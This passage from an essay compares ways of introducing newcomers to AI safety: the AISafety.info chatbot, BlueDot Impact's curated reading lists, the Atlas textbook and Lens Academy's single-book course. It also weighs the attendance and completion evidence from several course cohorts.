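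This order is sensible because an editor can correct a human-written answer once for everybody, whereas a generated answer may come out differently next time. But a human-written answer can still be poor. One visitor in the recordings asked a follow-up question about warning shots (smaller AI disasters that might alert people before an unrecoverable one) and got a single line that looked unfinished.

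The recordings are also some of the best evidence of how people use the chatbot. Many visits were very short. Some people clicked on a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but fewer asked another. A minority had serious questions of their own. Someone in São Paulo wanted to know why a superintelligent AI wouldn't change its own objective, and a game programmer in Cape Town asked for advice about moving into AI safety. Others wrote in Spanish or Chinese. The reviewer found the answers to the serious questions satisfactory, though this was one insider's judgment, and the recordings can't show whether the visitors agreed. At least two questions, including one about whether AI will kill everyone, got an error message or no response.

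### Competition from general chatbots

General chatbots can now search the web and cite what they find, so a newcomer could ask one about the orthogonality thesis and never visit AISafety.info. The site's own chatbot, Stampy, gets little advantage from its underlying technology. In 2024 it ran on Anthropic's Claude, and it often named Anthropic when visitors asked who had built it. Anything the site adds has to come from its editors and its document collection.

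The Alignment Research Dataset is useful because AI safety researchers publish a lot outside journals. The forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a literature survey by Claude, a general model. Commenters noticed that the survey included nothing from the journal Distill and missed two pieces from Transformer Circuits, a site for interpretability research. The dataset draws on both, and another commenter asked whether Claude had found it. It is free to download, so other developers can use it too.

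Stampy looks weaker on unusual questions. In October 2025, the rival chatbot's developer said that Stampy did not perform well on them and that some of the rival's answers were better than AISafety.info's human-written ones. The developer was promoting a competing product, but an AISafety.info team member partly agreed. The team member thought Stampy had improved a lot on unusual questions, especially in a test version, but found its answers too dense for the average person. The team also hadn't managed to make it show curiosity about visitors' own beliefs. The rival's developer cares most about persuasion, while Stampy's team cares most about linking to sources, which is more useful to a reader who wants to check a claim.

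Stampy's AI Safety Info mentions plans for an improved chatbot that would satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning about extinction, and for another that would help people reason better. Even if the team's fundraising appeal had reached its goal, the money would have lasted only three to four months.

In 2023, AISafety.info had 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days, though Steven Kaas, who led the writing fellows, said little could be concluded from that number about the longer term. No newer count appears to be public. In March 2026, the homepage asked visitors to take a three-minute survey to help the team set its priorities, but the survey would miss most people who left the site quickly.

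There also doesn't seem to be a published test of whether visitors learn anything. A commenter on the rival chatbot described a survey in which the commenter's group asked people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, showed them an article or video, and asked again. Typically 30% to 65% added AI or moved it up the list. The same survey would be cheap to run on AISafety.info, but it measures persuasion. Since the site's stated aim is to inform, a fairer test would ask visitors to explain the orthogonality thesis in their own words and give one good objection to it.

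## Is a textbook or FAQ a better start than a curated reading list?

While preparing its first application on Manifund, the Atlas team found that many AI safety courses around the world use BlueDot Impact's reading lists or small variations on them. BlueDot's own courses are free and online. The introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, has five units, which participants complete in five weeks or five days. For each unit, they read and write for about three hours, then join a two-hour video call with around eight others and an AI safety expert. *Technical AI Safety* has six units in the same format, and participants need to know the basics of how developers train language models.

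The readings are only part of the method. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) describes an earlier BlueDot course that combined them with exercises and discussions. Participants especially liked "teach-swap-explain" exercises, in which each person researched a topic, explained it to another participant and then discussed it with the whole group. In other sessions, they acted out a scenario about AGI or tried to break real AI models. When BlueDot asked what had been most valuable, 63% of responses mentioned the readings and exercises, and 50% mentioned the group discussions.

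Participants also rated each reading, and the required ones averaged 4.35 out of 5 across 6,118 ratings. BlueDot used the ratings to decide what to change. It dropped an article about the chipmaker Nvidia, which had scored 3.7, but kept some other weak readings because it couldn't find better ones that taught the same points. A curator depends on somebody having already explained the idea well. BlueDot found no good introduction to scalable oversight, so it wrote one.

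### Reading lists change, but copies may not

BlueDot Impact has changed its reading lists a lot, so a list of links isn't necessarily more static than an online textbook. In 2023, its *Unit 1* had nine required readings on artificial general intelligence, estimated to take 1 hour 50 minutes. BlueDot redesigned all its courses in 2025. When it announced the change, it explained that OpenAI's o3 model had convinced the staff that AI was advancing faster than the courses assumed, so they interviewed more than 50 experts. The new courses followed the principle of "defense in depth", which means having several independent safeguards in case one fails.

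That design didn't last long either. In spring 2026, the outline of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* still had a unit called "Defence in Depth". By September, a unit comparing strategies for the transition to AGI had replaced it, and the first unit had a new case study about an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

BlueDot Impact lets local groups copy its reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents without asking, provided that they give credit and don't present the course as an official one. But BlueDot doesn't own most of the readings, so a group that wants to translate one may need the original author's permission. The Atlas is easier to adapt in this respect because it is open source.

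Whether a local course stays current depends on whether the group links to a reading list or copies it. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, which runs from November 23 to December 21, 2026, links each of its five sessions to BlueDot Impact's page for that unit. The course names 27 core readings, 12 of them from 2026. A Toronto group, TAISI, instead put "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's eight-week Alignment curriculum on its own page in 2025 to make it easier to access. BlueDot no longer lists that course. The Toronto page still has some use, since BlueDot's newer technical course also covers scalable oversight and interpretability, but a student who finds the page now will be following a syllabus that BlueDot has replaced.

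Some copies are much older. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from an early version of the AI Safety Fundamentals syllabus, is still online and includes "AI and compute", an OpenAI analysis from 2018. A printed or downloaded textbook can also go out of date.

A reading list usually takes less work to update than a textbook. A curator can replace one reading and leave the others alone, whereas the Atlas team needs at least 20 hours to upgrade a section. However, a new reading may not fit the existing exercises, and a redesign that starts with 50 interviews takes a lot of work. An FAQ shares the list's advantage, because editors can correct one answer at a time.

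### The case for a single explanation

The main advantage of a textbook is coherence, since readers don't have to reconcile different authors' terms for the same idea. But a textbook needs careful editing to stay consistent. The Atlas, for example, uses "reward hacking" with two different meanings.

A textbook also needs to introduce the subject only once. Two of BlueDot's nine readings from 2023, "Four Background Claims" and "AGI Safety From First Principles", both explain why machines might become more intelligent than people and why that could be dangerous. Each author had to make that case because readers might not have seen the other's version. Some repetition helps people remember, but a course with two or three hours of reading a week has little time for it.

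Curators can partly solve both problems by writing notes between the readings. In BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion*, the course author connects a post by the researcher Richard Ngo to earlier readings on coups and deterrence, and says that "the governance reading is mine, not his." Notes like this give students some of the interpretation a textbook would provide, and students still read Ngo's own post. But the notes take time to write and need revising whenever the list changes.

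Consistent difficulty is another argument for a textbook. Lucy and Josh, who taught from the Atlas at UBC, point out in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that BlueDot might assign a simple blog post and then a technical paper, so the same student could be bored by one and lost in the other. Jones found that most very low ratings came from people who thought a reading was too easy or too hard, in about equal numbers, and concluded that the balance was right. But a reading can have the right difficulty on average and still suit few readers. With a textbook of consistent difficulty, though, the same students may struggle every week. UBC reduced this risk by grouping students partly by technical knowledge.

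The Atlas team also blamed reading lists for high dropout. In the AI Safety Fundamentals cohorts that Grey joined, about half the participants had left by the fourth week, and often only two or three of the original 10 to 12 still came regularly at the end. Participants complained most often that they couldn't keep up or that the readings took far longer than the syllabus estimated.

BlueDot's later results suggest that reading lists don't have to lose so many people. In the March 2024 course, 74% of participants attended the last session before the project phase, compared with an estimated 44% a year earlier. Both courses used selected readings, so the improvement must have come from something other than the format, such as better readings, better activities or a different group of applicants. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that in the next round, 67%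 of participants attended session 8 and half completed a project.

### The case for several authors

With a reading list, students can read researchers' disagreements firsthand. Montréal's fourth session assigns *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal for getting through the transition to AGI, along with critiques by Tom Davidson and Richard Ngo. It also assigns Eli Lifland's comparison of possible plans, and Lifland co-wrote *Plan A*. Students can see which objections the critics consider most serious, how confident each writer is, and when two of them are talking past each other.

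A textbook can report the same dispute in a few paragraphs, and the Atlas and AISafety.info both include criticisms of ideas they explain. A summary is faster to read, and probably clearer for someone who doesn't know the background, but the student then relies on the summarizer to choose the right details. For example, students who had read the two biosecurity studies themselves might have noticed the caveats that Acelas found missing from the Atlas's talk.

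The students at UBC were divided about this too. A couple wrote in feedback forms that they wanted a variety of readings to hear different perspectives on AI safety.

A list with many authors may still contain little disagreement, though, because the curator might choose people who mostly agree. Jones reports that when BlueDot's participants had to vote on controversial statements, they "agreed probably too much", and the staff had to look for statements that would divide them. The readings may have been too similar, or people who apply for an AI safety course may already have similar views. In either case, a list needs readings chosen for their opposing views, as Montréal's has for Plan A.

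Grey and colleagues now say their book complements BlueDot's courses. They say BlueDot does "a great job" of selecting existing explanations, while the Atlas provides a base that other programs can build on. In their first application, they called the existing courses a "patchwork" of links and hoped BlueDot would adopt the Atlas as its textbook. The newer position makes more sense, because a curator can assign a textbook chapter for the basics and then original papers for the arguments. BlueDot had already included some of Segerie's writing in its interpretability curriculum.

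| | Textbook | FAQ | Curated reading list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | High, if the authors keep terms consistent | Consistent terms are possible, but readers choose the order | Depends on the curator's order and notes |
| Exposure to disagreement | Mostly through the authors' summaries | Mostly through the editors' summaries | Direct, if the curator includes opponents |
| Cost of updating | High for each section | Low for each answer, but there are hundreds | Low for each reading, if a good replacement exists |
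| Active learning | Needs exercises or discussion | Readers pursue their own questions, but nobody checks their understanding | Needs exercises or discussion |

### Active learning with one book

None of the three formats makes people practice what they have read. Lens Academy, a nonprofit that teaches about the risk from superintelligent AI, tried to add that practice in 2026 with a six-week course around a single book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Lens Academy argues that broad introductions give people some exposure to AI safety but often leave them unable to explain why alignment is hard.

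*Reflections on Lens Academy*, written by a participant, describes how students there studied. After each chapter, they wrote down everything they could remember before looking back at the text, a technique psychologists call retrieval practice. They noted what had confused them and which claims they doubted, then answered questions that required them to explain or evaluate an argument. An AI tutor commented on their reasoning. They also met weekly for a group discussion and had a partner who checked that they had done the reading.

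The participant had worried that one book would feel restrictive, but found that discussions could build on earlier chapters and everyone could refer to the same material. This is encouraging, though it comes from one enthusiastic person who already believed that AI safety was important. The book also argues for one very strong conclusion, so a student could become good at recalling and defending its argument without encountering serious objections, unless the extra materials or other students raised them.

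Lens Academy's founder said that the book isn't perfect and that the course will probably add other resources, including some on the wider AI safety field. The founder also said the academy's other courses use dozens of separate resources. Lens Academy puts its cost at under $10 per student, with volunteer facilitators and automated administration, so small groups may be able to afford this kind of practice too.

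Getting people to do the readings and exercises is still difficult. *AI Safety University Organizing*, the 2024 retrospective from 13 university groups, includes a poll from a workshop of about 15 organizers, who favored reading during sessions by 9 votes to 2, partly because many participants don't read thoroughly at home. An organizer from Buenos Aires replied that most people there did read the material beforehand, but almost nobody did the exercises.

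Short texts work better when groups read during sessions. A group could get through a blog post or one of the Atlas's chapter summaries, but the full risks chapter takes about two hours. The organizers also thought BlueDot's curricula were a strong base, although they split 6.5 to 6 on whether groups should avoid changing them much. They described their views as rough early guesses, and they had no measurements of what students learned from different materials.

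### AI Safety Collab's results

AI Safety Collab, the program of local courses that has used the Atlas, has published some of the most detailed results. AIS Collab Germany reports on two cohorts, each with an alignment and a governance track. It counts anyone who attended at least one session as an active participant.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 63 | 60 |
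| Completed the course | 30 (48%) | 38 (63%) |
| Weekly attendance | About 90% at first, 40% by week 8 | About 78% at first, 38% by weeks 6–7, 48% at the end |
| Would recommend to a peer (out of 10) | About 7.8 | About 7 |
| Survey replies | About 18 | About 8 |

The organizers don't say which materials each cohort used, but they recommend "stable, well-curated materials" such as BlueDot's "until the custom textbook matures". This suggests that at least one cohort had tried the textbook and found it unfinished. The textbook was probably the Atlas, since some cohorts in Germany had used early drafts of it. The organizers also wanted more consistent materials, so some participants may have used a mixture.

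Even if the two cohorts had clearly used different materials, these figures couldn't show which materials were better. In winter, completions were evenly divided between alignment and governance, while in summer 32 of the 38 were in alignment. The number of moderators fell from 16 to 9. Completion rose by 16 percentage points, but with about 60 people in each cohort, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

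The survey is even weaker evidence because it had only eight replies. A single score of 2 instead of 8 would lower the average by 0.75, nearly the whole difference between the two cohorts. People who left early may also have been less likely to reply. It is also unclear what counted as completing the course. If the attendance percentages refer to active participants, only about 29 people were attending at the end of the summer course, yet 38 completed it.

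For the much larger spring 2025 cohort, the organizers left placeholders for the completion and attendance figures. For summer 2025, AI Safety Collab chose the Atlas for its technical track and BlueDot's materials for governance. This suggests the organizers now considered the Atlas good enough for technical teaching. The split was also practical, because BlueDot had a full governance course and the Atlas had only one chapter on governance. Comparing the two tracks wouldn't settle which format works better, since they differ in subject and probably in the kind of student they attract.

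The same announcement advertised a 63% completion rate and a satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10 from previous rounds. The completion rate matches the German summer cohort's, but the satisfaction score is well above that cohort's recommendation score, so it may come from another round or a different survey question.

### Direct comparisons

No controlled comparison of the formats appears to be public. The closest evidence is a claim in the Atlas team's first application that 90% of participants at ML4Good bootcamps preferred a beta version of the book to BlueDot's materials. The team didn't say how many people answered or whether they had read both. Segerie had taught at six of these bootcamps, so some participants may have been judging their own teacher's book.

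The team also observed that students overwhelmingly chose the single text over the list of links when given the choice. This is useful evidence of what students want, but they might prefer the text because it is shorter or easier, even if they would learn more from struggling with the originals.

UBC's experience is similarly hard to interpret. In a comment on Grey and colleagues' second application, Josh Thorsteinson of UBC AI Safety called the Atlas "the right choice" for the group's introductory course. But in their longer account, Lucy and Josh weren't sure whether the Atlas or a mixture of sources like BlueDot's was better. They thought the course had kept an unusually high share of its students, and suggested that free dinner might be the reason.

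Lens Academy could run a much better test, since it already teaches from both a single book and separate resources. It could randomly assign new students to one or the other for the same topic and keep the exercises, tutor and discussions the same. Graders who didn't know what each student had read could score the students' explanations of an argument and of the best objection to it.
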